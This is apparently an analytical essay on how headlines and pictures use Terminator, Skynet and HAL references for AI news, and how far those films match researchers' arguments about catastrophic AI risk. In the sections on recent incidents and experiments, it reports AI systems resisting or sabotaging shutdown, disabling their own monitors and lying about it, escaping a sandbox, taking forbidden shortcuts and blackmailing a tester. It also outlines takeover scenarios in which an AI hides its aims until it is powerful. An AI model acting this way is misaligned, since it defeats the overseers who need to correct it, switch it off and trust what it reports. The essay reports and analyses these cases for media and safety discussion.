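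Silver or teal is probably safer than any skin tone. He et al. recommend neutral colours because their participants liked them, but add that nobody has shown that such colours stop people from seeing a race. Sparrow (2019), in *Do robots have race?*, suspects that people may see even a silver robot as White. Changing the colour also leaves the robot's face, body and job the same. If the story is about software, a robot of any colour is inaccurate. A picture of the program in use avoids that error and the question of the robot's race or gender.

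## Using Skynet, HAL 9000 and other films in headlines

A headline can refer to the Terminator films even when the picture shows no robot, because the picture desk doesn't write the headline. *For some, so-called 'Skynet Day' came too close to sci-fi* (Kellman and Bahr, 2026), an Associated Press story, covered a real event in which an OpenAI model escaped from its sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. "Skynet Day" was a nickname for 22 July 2026. ABC7 Los Angeles (2026) ran the story with Skynet in the headline and a picture that, judging by its file name, shows Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

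### What the film is there to do

In the AP headline, Skynet is shorthand for a plot that Kellman and Bahr take several sentences to retell. In *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*, Drezner explains that writers want such a shortcut because people understand a new problem through the examples that come to mind most easily. History has few examples of the world nearly ending, especially because of a new technology. Experts use films this way too. Ian Hogarth, who co-writes an annual report on the state of AI, used *Jurassic Park* in a *Financial Times* essay about the race to build more powerful systems.

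Other headlines use films for jokes. *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That* (Toback, 2026), published on a Duke University blog in April 2026, describes a study in which AI models defied instructions in order to save other AI agents from deletion. The title plays on HAL's line "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that." The *Wall Street Journal* headline "It's Judgment Day for Killer Robots at the United Nations" (13 May 2014) takes the *Terminator* films' name for the day Skynet attacks humanity and uses it to mean that the robots are on trial.

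A headline can also use a film as a warning. The Indian news agency IANS used the headline *AI poised at threshold of 'Terminator' moment* for Bhattacharya (2026) on 6 June 2026, and Nagaland Post (2026) reprinted the story under it two days later.

Critics use the films to dismiss people who warn about AI. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Drezner was answering, had divided the AI safety community into people with concerns about biased content and "people who saw Terminator too many times". A headline can do this without naming a film. On 27 February 2013 *Forbes* ran "Fear and the Killer Robot Meme", in which Gregory McNeal accused campaigners against autonomous weapons of scare tactics. The word "meme" leads readers to expect an article about a catchphrase, whatever they think of the weapons.

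These uses overlap. Kellman and Bahr quote a Reddit user who joked that Skynet had arrived under the pleasant name of Lavender, an Israeli military system that ranks people by how likely they are to be militants. The comment is both a joke and an accusation. Tone of voice would help convey the meaning in conversation, but a headline has none, so a writer who means one thing by "Skynet" should expect some readers to take it as another.

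### One story, several headlines

The AP worded its headline carefully, using "for some", "so-called" and quotation marks to attribute the nickname to other people. The article then states that the Skynet of the films "is not at hand".

Other newsrooms kept the article and changed the headline. Hürriyet Daily News' *A rogue AI agent sparks Skynet fears*, published the next day, has no quotation marks and turns a nickname into a report of public fear. The Star's *'Skynet Day' came too close to sci-fi* (2026) followed a day later. The Malaysian paper kept "For some, so-called" in the page's title but left it out of the title shown when someone shares the link. Ohio's Tribune Chronicle ran the article as *‘Skynet Day’* (2026), with nothing else in the headline to explain what had happened.

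ABC7 kept the original wording, but its summary for shared links begins with the claim that Skynet "looks more and more realistic in 2026", and the sentence that corrects this impression is about halfway down the article. A caveat around a film title is evidently easy to lose, since each of these changes makes the headline shorter or punchier, and an editor could make any of them without intending to change its meaning. A wire reporter who doesn't want "Skynet" to appear without its caveat should probably leave it out of the headline and use it in the text, where there is room to explain it.

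### Name the feature, then check the event

A writer can test a film reference by completing the sentence "Like Skynet, this system ..." The ending has to name a particular feature of the film that the reported event shares. If the only ending that works is "is an AI" or "is frightening", the reference adds no information to the headline.

For the July break-in, the sentence could end with "acted outside its makers' control", which is true and is why people thought of Skynet. But Skynet is a military network that becomes self-aware and starts a nuclear war in which three billion people die, and none of that happened at Hugging Face. (Whether Skynet resembles what researchers fear from future systems is a separate question.) Kellman and Bahr mention two scenes that fit the break-in better. In *Jurassic Park*, the velociraptors work out how to open a door, and in *Aliens*, the alien queen learns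 to use an elevator. The July news was also about something getting out of its enclosure. But "escaped" is shorter than either comparison, and readers don't need to know a film to understand it.

The IANS headline does badly on this test. The story opens with a viral video of a dancing robot that hit a boy in the face, then moves to what it calls an unrelated development, a warning about AI from the company Anthropic. Like a Terminator, the dancing robot has a body and has done harm, but nothing in the description suggests that it was hunting a chosen victim, as a Terminator does. Anthropic's warning doesn't involve a robot.

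HAL is the obvious comparison for systems that resist being switched off. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that looks for dangerous abilities in AI, reported that three OpenAI models had sabotaged their shutdown mechanism, even when told to allow the shutdown. TipRanks, a site for investors, used HAL's line in the headline of an undated article, *‘I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t Do That’ Moment Has Arrived*. Pastor and Alfaro waited until the opening paragraph of *OpenAI Just Demonstrated That AI Systems No Longer Obey Unconditionally* to mention HAL, and described the scene there so that readers who hadn't seen the film could follow.

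This comparison is fair, with reservations. HAL tries to prevent its own disconnection, and in a sense the models did too. But in the famous line, HAL openly refuses to let an astronaut back into the ship, whereas one of the models, according to TipRanks, rewrote the shutdown script. The models also did this only sometimes, as Live Science's *OpenAI's 'smartest' AI model was explicitly told to shut down* makes clear just below its headline. The joke on the Duke blog fits less well, because HAL protects itself and the study was about models protecting *other* models.

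The harder case came in October 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had weakened the systems that monitor them. According to *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), an AFP report in The Korea Times, one agent, which had been told not to send messages on the workplace chat app, switched off security alerts while fixing a testing system. Three days later, another agent removed its monitor while copying code from a different project, then told the human programmer that it hadn't.

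The false denial is the part most like HAL, which becomes a danger to a crew that trusts what it tells them. The first agent is closer to HAL's opposite, since it may have switched off the alerts because it took an instruction too literally. OpenAI said it could not yet tell whether the agents had been overzealous about instructions or had a tendency to evade monitoring. A headline with HAL in it would have settled that question for the reader in favour of evasion. (In the sequel, *2010*, HAL's designer blames the killings on contradictory orders, which would make the comparison much better, but few readers will be thinking of the sequel.)

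Several newsrooms wrote headlines that don't refer to a film. Semafor published *OpenAI agents disabled internal misbehavior monitoring system* (Rao, 2026), Engadget published *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* (Moon, 2026), and ABC News published *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). All three are plain and alarming enough, and readers learn from each one what the software did.

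A headline can suggest a motive without mentioning a film. TechRepublic's *These AI Models From OpenAI Defy Shutdown Commands, Sabotage Scripts* (2025) uses "defy" and "sabotage", which imply that the models knew what they were doing. The experiment by Hou and colleagues suggests that such verbs have little effect on readers' opinions. They are at least easier to defend than "HAL", because a reporter can point to the altered script.

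Film comparisons can pass the test if the speaker explains them. In 2016 Paul Selva, then the second-highest officer in the US military, spoke of "the Terminator conundrum". He meant that machines might be able to decide to kill people, and do so, before anyone had agreed on rules for them. The comparison passes because Selva specified the feature he had in mind, and a weapon of that kind would have it.

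### The campaign against killer robots

The longest-running argument about the Terminator comparison concerns weapons that choose and attack targets on their own. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that began in 2013, wants a treaty to ban them. Opponents such as McNeal argued that the campaign's name exploited films to frighten people.

The political scientist Charli Carpenter interviewed leading campaigners and attended their events for *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016). The campaigners suggested that they used the "killer robot" label mainly to get the media's attention, and it seems to have worked. In an earlier post for Duck of Minerva, *Friday Nerd Blegging* (2013), Carpenter wrote that the media and independent bloggers were doing most of the science fiction framing, rather than the campaign groups.

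They still referred to films. Mary Wareham, who wrote for the campaign, published "Robocop Hits the Right Messages" on its website in February 2014 and "Science Fiction May Become Reality with Killer Robots" for Human Rights Watch that May. A campaigner who expects to hear about the Terminator in every interview may as well bring up a film first and say which part of it matters.

Carpenter suggests that silly film references can also calm an ugly argument and remind opponents that they belong to the same circle. In January 2013, for example, Tom Malinowski, who worked for Human Rights Watch but was acting independently, posted a satirical Terminator video on the legal blog Lawfare during a debate with lawyers who opposed a ban. Such jokes probably work less well in newspaper headlines, because the readers don't belong to one circle.

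Carpenter also tested the charge of scaremongering. In a YouGov survey of 1,000 Americans, described on the politics blog Duck of Minerva, half were asked about "autonomous weapons" and half about "killer robots". Another question compared "lethal robots" with dry military language. The wording made almost no difference to the answers. Nearly 40% strongly opposed such weapons, and Carpenter concluded that people fear the machines themselves, whatever anyone calls them.

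A reader of the blog raised the opposite worry, that comic-book language would make a serious issue easy to belittle. Carpenter replied that the survey was partly meant to compare these two possibilities and had found little effect in either direction. With 500 people per version, a gap of less than about six percentage points could easily be due to chance, so the survey rules out only a large effect of the label.

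What people are told about the weapons seems to affect their opinion more than the name used, which made little difference. Duck of Minerva's *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), a reply to Carpenter by another researcher, reports that support rises when a survey presents the weapons as necessary.

### What film references do to readers

Paul Scharre, who has written a book on autonomous weapons, wonders whether people would fear them if James Cameron had never made the Terminator films. Kevin Young and Carpenter made the best attempt to find out, which they described on Good Authority, a political science site. They gave a representative sample of 1,000 Americans a list of popular films and series, including several with killer robots, and asked which ones they had seen. Half were asked this before the questions about autonomous weapons and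 half afterwards. If thinking about the films turns people against the weapons, those asked about the films first should have been more hostile.

On the whole, people who had just answered questions about films were not more opposed to the weapons. The phrase "killer robots" didn't make a difference either, although this may be the same survey as Carpenter's, in which case it isn't independent confirmation. But people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed, and more strongly so if they had just answered the questions about films.

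Those two findings about fans aren't equally good evidence. Nobody assigned people to watch science fiction, so the fans may already have differed from everyone else. The order of the questions was varied experimentally, so that finding is better evidence that a reminder of the films matters to people who know them well. But it comes from one small group within the sample, and a list of films in a survey is a different kind of reminder from a headline. Few people mentioned science fiction when they explained their views in their own words.

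Fans of the genre are not hostile to AI in general. *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) draws on the same March 2020 survey as the experiment with film villains, and on second interviews with 1,205 of the 1,936 respondents about six months later. How often people watched science fiction didn't predict their support for AI or how that support changed.

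Science fiction viewing did matter in combination with other habits. Among people who followed technology news nearly every day, predicted support was 2.89 on a scale from 0 to 4 for the keenest science fiction viewers and 2.30 for those who seldom or never watched it. Conversation had the opposite association. Among the keenest viewers, predicted support was 1.77 for those who talked about technology nearly every day and 2.65 for those who rarely did. Brewer and colleagues suggest that menacing machines are better material for conversation than helpful ones.

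These numbers describe people at the extremes. Adding all three tested combinations of habits raised the share of variation the model explained from 48.5% to only 49.3%. People also chose their own habits, so the results can't show cause and effect. They give reason to doubt any simple claim that films have scared the public, but they don't support a much stronger conclusion.

The survey also shows that few people think of these films first when they hear about AI. Of the 1,936 respondents asked for their first thought, 554 said something about robots, but only 35 named the Terminator or Skynet, and 10 named HAL or *2001*. Many more would no doubt recognise the names, which the survey didn't test. But HAL is the more obscure choice, and a reader who doesn't recognise it will get nothing from the headline.

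People can know a film's plot without having seen it. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest who were not studying science or technology, half in 2021–22 and half in 2024–25. They asked each student to imagine a very bad and a very good future with AI, however unlikely, and asked separately what the student expected to happen. About a third used a film title as shorthand and assumed the interviewer would understand. One answered "Like the Matrix!" Another had never seen *The Terminator* but felt influenced by it. Fifty of the 60 brought up science fiction unprompted, though only 15 said they liked it.

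Most of them didn't take the films as forecasts. Only two thought science fiction highly realistic, and six thought it entirely unrealistic. They usually thought that the films exaggerate a real problem and that anything so extreme was perhaps 100 or 200 years away. If newspaper readers think the same way, "Skynet" may be a poor choice for a headline about a current event, because it could make the event sound remote. Vicsek and Pinter didn't test this with headlines.

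Their main finding is what they call an "imagination gap". The students could describe a disaster in detail, with uprisings and burning cities, but their good futures were vague or looked much like the present with better household appliances. Vicsek and Pinter think the students lacked stories about good futures, not hope. That is plausible, although a peaceful future may also be harder to describe because less happens in it. Because of this gap, headline writers can nearly always find a familiar film to illustrate bad news about AI, but hardly ever one for good news.

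By the second round of interviews, many students had used ChatGPT or something like it, and they relied less on films and more on their own experience. The study included only 60 students from one city, so it can't show how common any of this is. But the change is what one would expect if film references are most useful to people who have no experience with AI, and over a billion people have now used tools like ChatGPT.

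Nobody appears to have published a count of how often headlines mention these films, so we don't know whether such references are becoming more common. In the closest study, Brewer and colleagues examined 114 American news stories about AI from 2020 and found that 33% presented AI as dangerous or out of control and 55% as a source of progress, but they didn't record film titles. An auditor could search a newspaper's headlines for "Skynet", "Terminator" and "HAL 9000", discard the film reviews, and divide each month's total by the number of headlines about AI that month. Otherwise, an increase in AI coverage could be mistaken for a growing tendency to mention the films.

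## How far the Terminator resembles the risk researchers describe

A headline writer who compares a recent event to Skynet can check the comparison against what happened. But catastrophic AI risk mostly concerns systems that nobody has built yet, so a writer covering it has to compare the films with researchers' arguments.

Many of the people who make those arguments dislike the comparison. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how to keep very capable AI under control. In MIRI's 2018 podcast transcript *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”*, he complains about journalists who put a picture of the Terminator on every article about the subject. Harris, the host, calls the idea of spontaneously malicious robots "a cartoon fear". On another podcast in 2021, the journalist Kelsey Piper similarly complained about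 stories in which robots "develop a deep loathing for humanity" and arrive with guns.

The Terminator certainly arrives with a gun. Whether the machines loathe anybody is a question about the script.

### The motives of Skynet and HAL

*AI Risk is like Terminator; Stop Saying It's Not* (2022), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by the pseudonymous writer skluug, draws on the films' dialogue. In the first film, a soldier from the future explains that the defence computers grew intelligent and saw "all people as a threat, not just the ones on the other side". *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991) adds that Skynet learned so quickly that its operators panicked and tried to switch it off. Skynet then fired missiles at Russia, knowing that the counterattack would kill its enemies at home.

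Neither speech mentions hatred. skluug suspects that critics are thinking of *The Matrix*, in which a machine compares humanity to a plague.

HAL has a clearer motive. On the way to Jupiter, it reports a fault that the astronauts can't find. Two of them shut themselves in a pod to discuss disconnecting it, but HAL reads their lips through the window. It kills one of them outside the ship, cuts off life support to three colleagues in hibernation, and refuses to let the last astronaut back in, saying the mission is too important to put at risk. He forces his way in and disconnects HAL.

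Both plots come close to illustrating what researchers call instrumental convergence, the claim that systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on and gaining resources. Yudkowsky compares this to a con man who doesn't enjoy lying but does it to get money.

Suppose a robot scores 1 if it delivers a cup of coffee and 0 if it doesn't, and nothing else affects its score. A person in the room has a 1% chance of switching it off on the way. If the robot ignores that person, its expected score is 0.99. If it can first press a button that disables the person, its expected score is 1, so the highest-scoring plan includes pressing the button. The robot doesn't need to hate anyone or fear death to choose this plan. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces a public online argument from 2019 in which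 the computer scientist Stuart Russell put forward this case, without the numbers.

HAL fits the example well, because it has a job to finish and its crew might stop it. Skynet fits less well. Viewers never learn from the two speeches what it is ultimately trying to achieve, and starting a nuclear war would make little sense if its job was to defend the United States. It "becomes self-aware" and then fights for its life, which sounds more like a survival instinct than a means to something else. Researchers don't need self-awareness to explain why an AI model might avoid being switched off. *When AI Says It Feels* (2026) notes that they have discussed this behaviour as instrumental convergence, since a model can't finish its task after a shutdown. skluug is therefore right that Skynet isn't motivated by hatred, but Skynet only matches instrumental convergence if the viewer supplies a goal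 for it.

### The android on screen and the war off it

Matthew Yglesias, the journalist who interviewed Piper, took up skluug's argument in *The case for Terminator analogies* (2022). He points out that most of the films' screen time goes to an android in a leather jacket who gets into fights, while the part that resembles AI risk, Skynet starting a nuclear war, happens off screen. Someone who hears "Terminator" and thinks of the android will reasonably conclude that people who worry about AI are worried about a strong android with a shotgun.

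Like the android, time travel is not essential to the story of Skynet's creation and attack. It is how the killer reaches 1984. skluug concedes that time travel is absurd, but adds that nobody who asks whether AI risk is like the Terminator is asking about that part.

The android in the Terminator films obeys whoever controls it. In the first film, Skynet sends it to kill a particular woman, and it tries to do so. In the second, the human resistance reprograms a similar android, which then follows its new orders to protect her son. The usual picture of the metal skull therefore shows an obedient weapon, whereas the risk that Yudkowsky describes comes from a system that its makers can't control.

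The Terminator's body is also misleading, because an AI could become dangerous without one. In *Your essential guide to the rise of the intelligent machines* (2014), Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave the example of an intelligent spam filter. Such a program might find that the surest way to stop spam is to shut down the internet or kill the spammers. Until it was powerful enough to do so, it would have a reason to seem harmless, because it could not filter anything after being switched off. It could gain power by trading shares, breaking into computers or becoming the assistant that everybody relies on.

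Butterick argues in *Domination* that an AI that wanted to fight people would have simpler and cheaper methods than building humanoid robot soldiers. Butterick calls the assumption that it would build them anyway the "Skynet fallacy".

Yudkowsky tried to show that an AI might be able to escape from a sealed computer using words alone. He played the AI in typed conversations with two people who had insisted they would never let one out, and both agreed to release it. The participants kept the conversations secret, so nobody can check what persuaded them, and two volunteers from a mailing list are weak evidence. But if an AI did escape this way, a photograph of the event would show someone reading a screen.

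### A war that people can win

Armstrong objects to the Terminator mainly because it has strength, armour and persistence but lacks extreme intelligence. Humans control the fate of chimpanzees because they are cleverer, not stronger, and Armstrong expects a much cleverer AI to have a similar advantage over humans. Armstrong's book *Smarter Than Us* makes this point as a joke. In its opening scene, which the technology think tank IEET reproduces, a Terminator machine-guns its way through a university computer department because Skynet fears a program on a small laptop there and wants it destroyed.

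One criticism of the comparison is that the films show a long war between roughly matched sides, which they do because there would be no film if humans had no chance. skluug accepts this criticism but draws the opposite conclusion, that the real risk is "worse than Terminator". Holden Karnofsky, a funder of AI safety research, makes nearly the same comparison in *AI could defeat all of us combined* (2022), which likens the threat to the Terminator films without the time travel or the human victory.

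skluug also says that the machines never do anything particularly clever, which is a little unfair to Skynet. Its attack on Russia gets one group of humans to kill another, and that is closer to what Armstrong has in mind than anything the android does.

Some people doubt that intelligence would be so decisive. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher then at Facebook, pointed out in the 2019 debate that a virus is far less intelligent than a person and can still kill one. A very clever machine would still need power and hardware, and people could attack both.

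### One bad day or a slow loss of control

Skynet goes online on 4 August 1997 and attacks on 29 August. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano says the stereotype of AI catastrophe is a powerful, malicious system that takes its creators by surprise, and he describes two other ways people could lose control.

In the first scenario, society hands more and more decisions to systems that pursue whatever is easy to measure. A police force might use AI to reduce complaints and make people feel safe. At first crime might fall, but eventually the system might score better on those measures by hiding failures and discouraging complaints. Companies, investors and governments would have similar problems. People would get richer for a while, and there might never be a moment when everyone agreed something had gone wrong.

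Christiano's second scenario is more violent. Some AI systems might come to seek influence, and they would do well in training because being helpful is a good way to gain it. They would stay helpful until a war, a cyberattack or some other crisis left people unable to recover from many automated systems failing at once. Christiano also imagines a quieter version, in which military leaders give an order and it is not carried out.

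A Vox article by Dylan Matthews, headlined "AI disaster won't look like the Terminator. It'll be creepier," contrasted Christiano's account with the film, but it took "influence" to mean persuasion. Christiano replied, in a comment that skluug quotes, that controlling the military was a central example and that the second scenario "really is more like Terminator". Christiano also expects something closer to the stereotype if AI improves very quickly. Researchers disagree about how sudden a catastrophe would be, so an editor can't rule out a Skynet comparison for its suddenness alone. The bigger difference is that the systems Christiano describes are numerous and already in use everywhere, while Skynet is a single machine that has just been switched on.

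Skynet is also a military system, whereas the most capable AI models in late 2026 come from companies that sell them to the public. But in the second film a private company, Cyberdyne, supplies the computers, which weakens the contrast. VICE's undated article *Terminator got the AI takeover wrong* describes military AI so far as more of an analytical tool than a decision-maker.

Yglesias considers the military setting one of the story's strengths. The heroine of *Terminator 2* thinks she can prevent the war by destroying one research programme, but the third film reveals that she only delayed it. Yglesias argues that the American military would not stop developing AI while its rivals continued. Yudkowsky similarly worries that AI developers in general might have a careless version ready two years before a safe one, but a picture of an android doesn't convey any of this.

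### The argument that the whole story is wrong

All these corrections assume that an AI might try to take control. LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador reject that assumption in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019). They argue that intelligence is a means of reaching goals and doesn't supply them. People associate intelligence with dominance because humans descend from primates that competed for rank. Female Asian elephants are also intelligent, but they live in cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy. AI did not go through natural selection, so it has no survival instinct unless somebody builds one in. If Zador and LeCun are right, the basic premise of HAL and Skynet is misleading and distracts people from likelier problems such as AI weapons and lost jobs.

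Russell's coffee robot is a reply to the point about evolution, because it has no survival instinct but still disables the person who might switch it off. Zador and LeCun's article gives a good reason to doubt that an AI would value survival for its own sake, but it doesn't address survival as a means to another goal.

LeCun's stronger answer in the debate was that nobody competent would leave out the safeguards. If the robot loses 0.05 points for disabling a person and gains only 0.01 for pressing the button, it leaves the person alone. He compared Russell's example to a car without brakes, which would be dangerous but which nobody would build.

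Choosing the penalties is the difficult part. If the chance of being switched off rises from 1% to 10%, pressing the button gains 0.1 and the same penalty is too small. A larger penalty would fix this, but the designers would also need to think of every other kind of harm, and Richard Mallah, another participant, doubted that anyone could list them all. LeCun gave an example of people changing a system's objective: Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell thought this proved the opposite, since Facebook had first given a very powerful system the wrong objective.

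Zador argued that killing people would rarely be a machine's best plan, because they would retaliate, and that a robot strong enough to ignore retaliation could simply put a force field around its off switch. Russell answered that a machine nobody can switch off is one of the things researchers are trying to prevent. The exchange suggests that extermination, the most memorable part of Skynet's plan in the films, isn't essential to the risk, since permanent loss of control would be a catastrophe even without violence.

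The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who moderated, thought that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem but that Russell was not. Bengio took the risk more seriously than LeCun did, but agreed that it was "quite different from the terminator scenarios" in the media.

Philosophers have since looked for gaps in the argument from instrumental convergence. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that an AI may have several goals. Staying on might serve one goal but conflict with another, such as respecting people's wishes, and an existential catastrophe would make many goals harder to achieve. An urgent request to shut down is also evidence that something has gone wrong, which could give the AI a reason to comply. Thorstad accepts that AI won't always do what people want, but compares this to a dog that sometimes disobeys its owner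 without threatening the owner's life. Defenders of the argument therefore need to show that an AI would care too little about people to heed even an emphatic warning.

*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* makes a narrower objection, disputing the claim that a rational AI would protect its goals from change. Even if the objection succeeds, the coffee robot still has a reason to avoid being switched off.

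### What current models do when someone tries to stop them

Researchers can now test some of this. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 AI models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models avoided the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Nobody had built a survival instinct into them, so anyone relying on Zador and LeCun's argument from evolution would have expected a different result.

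The models' resistance depended heavily on their instructions. When the researchers told the models to allow the shutdown, two of the three resisted in 2% of runs or fewer, but the third, Grok 4, still resisted in 72%. A team at Google DeepMind found that resistance disappeared in three leading models when the instructions explained exactly how to comply. It also disappeared when the team told the models that the shutdown would wipe them out and make way for a more capable system. A machine trying to preserve itself, as Skynet does, should have resisted more when told this, so the models were probably just trying to finish their maths tasks.

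In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tested ten models on more ordinary office tasks. Each task had an approved method and a tempting shortcut, such as taking credits from another team's budget or tampering with a machine's shutdown controls. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%). Telling them that the task was critical made no difference, but blocking the approved method raised the number of shortcuts from 4 to 37 in 210 runs. When the rules permitted the shortcut, models used it less often if it didn't help with the task.

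That pattern supports the idea behind instrumental convergence, since the models tended to take the shortcut when it was useful, but it gives little support to the idea of a machine at war with humanity. Two Gemini models accounted for two thirds of the cases, two other models never took a shortcut, and the researchers found no evidence of coherent plans against the users. In one task, GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team to keep a service running. GPT-5.5 faced the same shortage and reported it.

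The most film-like result comes from a test by the AI company Anthropic. Its model Claude Opus 4 learned from fictional emails that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and it threatened to reveal the affair. According to Space Daily's *Claude tried to blackmail its testers in 96% of trials* (2026), Anthropic later traced this behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. If so, part of the resemblance to HAL could be imitation of similar stories the model was trained on, though the blackmail would be just as harmful to a real executive.

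The experiments so far partly support both sides. Models can resist shutdown without a survival instinct, as Russell argued, and clear instructions usually prevent this, as LeCun might have expected. But the maths test gave models no way to cause serious harm, as Thorstad notes, and the office tasks took place in sealed test environments. These results can't show whether instructions would still work on a system capable of causing a catastrophe.

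### Skull, android, Skynet or HAL

The four images that editors use most often for this risk are accurate about different things:

| Image | What it gets right | What it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Red-eyed skull | People could die | Suggests malice and a physical attacker |
| Android | A machine can pursue a goal without hatred, and can look harmless | Has a body and a gun, and obeys whoever controls it |
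| Skynet | People hand over important decisions, then can't switch the system off | One self-aware military system, in a war that humans can win |
| HAL | A trusted assistant deceives people and resists shutdown to finish a job | The danger is limited to one ship, and one person can end it by hand |

HAL is the closest match to both the argument and the experiments. When the South African site TechCentral reprinted Armstrong's article as *Our machines could one day threaten us* (2014), it used a picture with the file name "hal-9000-640", which suits an article about intelligence much better than a metal skeleton would. The match is weakest at the end of HAL's story, when an astronaut disconnects it with a screwdriver. Common Dreams' *AI Shutdown Resistance* (2026), an opinion piece, argues that real AI may be harder to shut down than HAL was, and a copy in another data centre would keep running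 after the original was disconnected.

Skynet is a better reference for a story about the scale of the risk or about military competition, provided the writer explains which part of the plot is relevant. The reference works only in words, though, because Skynet has no face in the first two films, and an editor who searches for a picture of it will probably end up with one of the android.

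## Whether film imagery makes readers dismiss catastrophic risk

Even an accurate comparison to a film can backfire if people laugh at it. On a 2021 podcast with Kelsey Piper, Matthew Yglesias played a clip from *Terminator 2* and asked whether the danger was real. Piper answered that science fiction had damaged work on AI risk by making the subject seem ridiculous.

Some AI researchers who see no such danger make the opposite complaint, that the film makes the public too frightened rather than too relaxed. Yglesias's *The case for Terminator analogies* quotes a BBC article which warned that films like *Terminator* can create misplaced fears of all-powerful AI, much as *Jaws* did with sharks. "The reality is, that's not going to happen," Edward Grefenstette of Facebook's AI laboratory told the BBC. Each complaint could be true of some readers, but they can't both be true of the average reader.

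### What each side expects

Piper complains that film imagery trivializes the risk. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, who want the public to take AI risk more seriously, share this worry in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025). They grant that films give people familiar reference points, but fear that heroes and killer robots make an AI takeover seem like a subject for comic books instead of policy.

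skluug and Yglesias expect the reverse. They think the films make an abstract danger vivid and give people something to remember. The researchers in the BBC article think the films exaggerate the danger.

Other critics say that talk of catastrophe distracts people from harm that AI is already doing. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes, called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive and asked for discussion of actual risks instead. Some of the experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* made a similar point about Hollywood stories. One, an arts and humanities scholar, said that superintelligence is easy to talk about because the thought experiments are so vivid, but that this doesn't make it the greatest risk.

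Each claim predicts something different about readers who see a film picture above an article on catastrophic risk, compared with readers who see a neutral picture above the same article:

| Claim | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Trivialization | They think catastrophe less likely, or less worth attention | Their concern stays the same or rises |
| Vividness | They are more concerned, and remember more a month later | Neither concern nor memory improves |
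| Exaggeration | They overestimate the risk | Their estimates don't rise, or were too low to begin with |
| Distraction | They care less about other problems | Their concern about other problems holds steady |

If film imagery makes catastrophic risk vivid or exaggerates it, readers should become more concerned. Whether that is good depends on how large the risk really is, which no experiment on readers can settle. It is hard to claim both that the imagery trivializes catastrophic risk and that it distracts from present harms, because a reader who laughs at Skynet has no reason to worry less about biased software. A critic who makes both claims needs to say which readers each one applies to.

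### The fear of sounding crazy

skluug suspects that most people who reject the Terminator comparison have no particular objection to the plot. They know that the film strikes people as silly, they don't want AI risk to seem silly, and so they say that the two are different.

skluug thinks this is a mistake even as a tactic. The film seems silly largely because a machine tries to exterminate humanity, and someone who fears exactly that can't make it sound ordinary by denying the likeness. If the speaker says "it's not like *Terminator*" and then describes something that sounds just like it, listeners will wonder whether they have misunderstood or whether the speaker is hiding something. skluug would rather admit with good humour that the idea sounds crazy, and then stand by it. Yglesias scripts a version for parties. Asked whether the job is "like the Terminator", an AI safety researcher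 answers "Basically!" and immediately rules out androids with shotguns.

The advice is sensible for a conversation, where the speaker can watch the listener's reaction and add that the risk is basically like the film but without the android. It is less helpful for a picture, which can't include that qualification.

Several readers of the post replied that the right answer depends on the audience. One argued that engineers and policy officials tend to be practical and already sceptical, and decide quickly whether an idea deserves their time. A film reference might also lead them to think the speaker got the worry from a film. skluug accepted much of this and withdrew the charge that denying the likeness was "fundamentally dishonest", calling it too idealistic.

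They still differed over whose support matters most. If a modest number of specialists can make AI safe, it makes sense to avoid putting off engineers. If the work needs public money on the scale of the Moon landings, voters have to understand the problem, and few of them will listen to an explanation of instrumental convergence. skluug added that experts may also avoid a field that sounds strange to their friends and families. Another participant, who often explains AI risk to people, had found that mentioning the Terminator made the risk feel more real to them and no less plausible, especially if the differences between the film and the actual risk came up straight away. This is one person's impression, however, and the listeners may have been polite.

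The nearest evidence on engineers comes from *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), a survey of 111 people with training or experience in machine learning. Field randomly gave them one of four readings: a sober summary of the risk by Stuart Russell, an older warning about technology by Bill Joy, a dramatic near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a magazine article that didn't mention catastrophe. Their opinions barely moved, and no reading had a significantly different effect from the others. They found Russell's text the most convincing, which is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to avoid drama with this audience. But only 87 people continued past the readings, leaving about 22 in each group, so the experiment could reliably detect only a very large difference, of roughly 0.85 standard deviations.

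Field also found that 63% of the experts had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Those who knew it better were a little less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated (a correlation of −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation). Field suggests that experts may be sceptical partly because they meet cartoonish versions of the argument, such as the Terminator, more often than the technical one. One expert said the top misconception about catastrophic risk was the belief, from "many movies", that AI will become conscious and try to eliminate humans. But the survey didn't measure what films anyone had seen, and the correlation may exist because people who already worry about AI read more about it.

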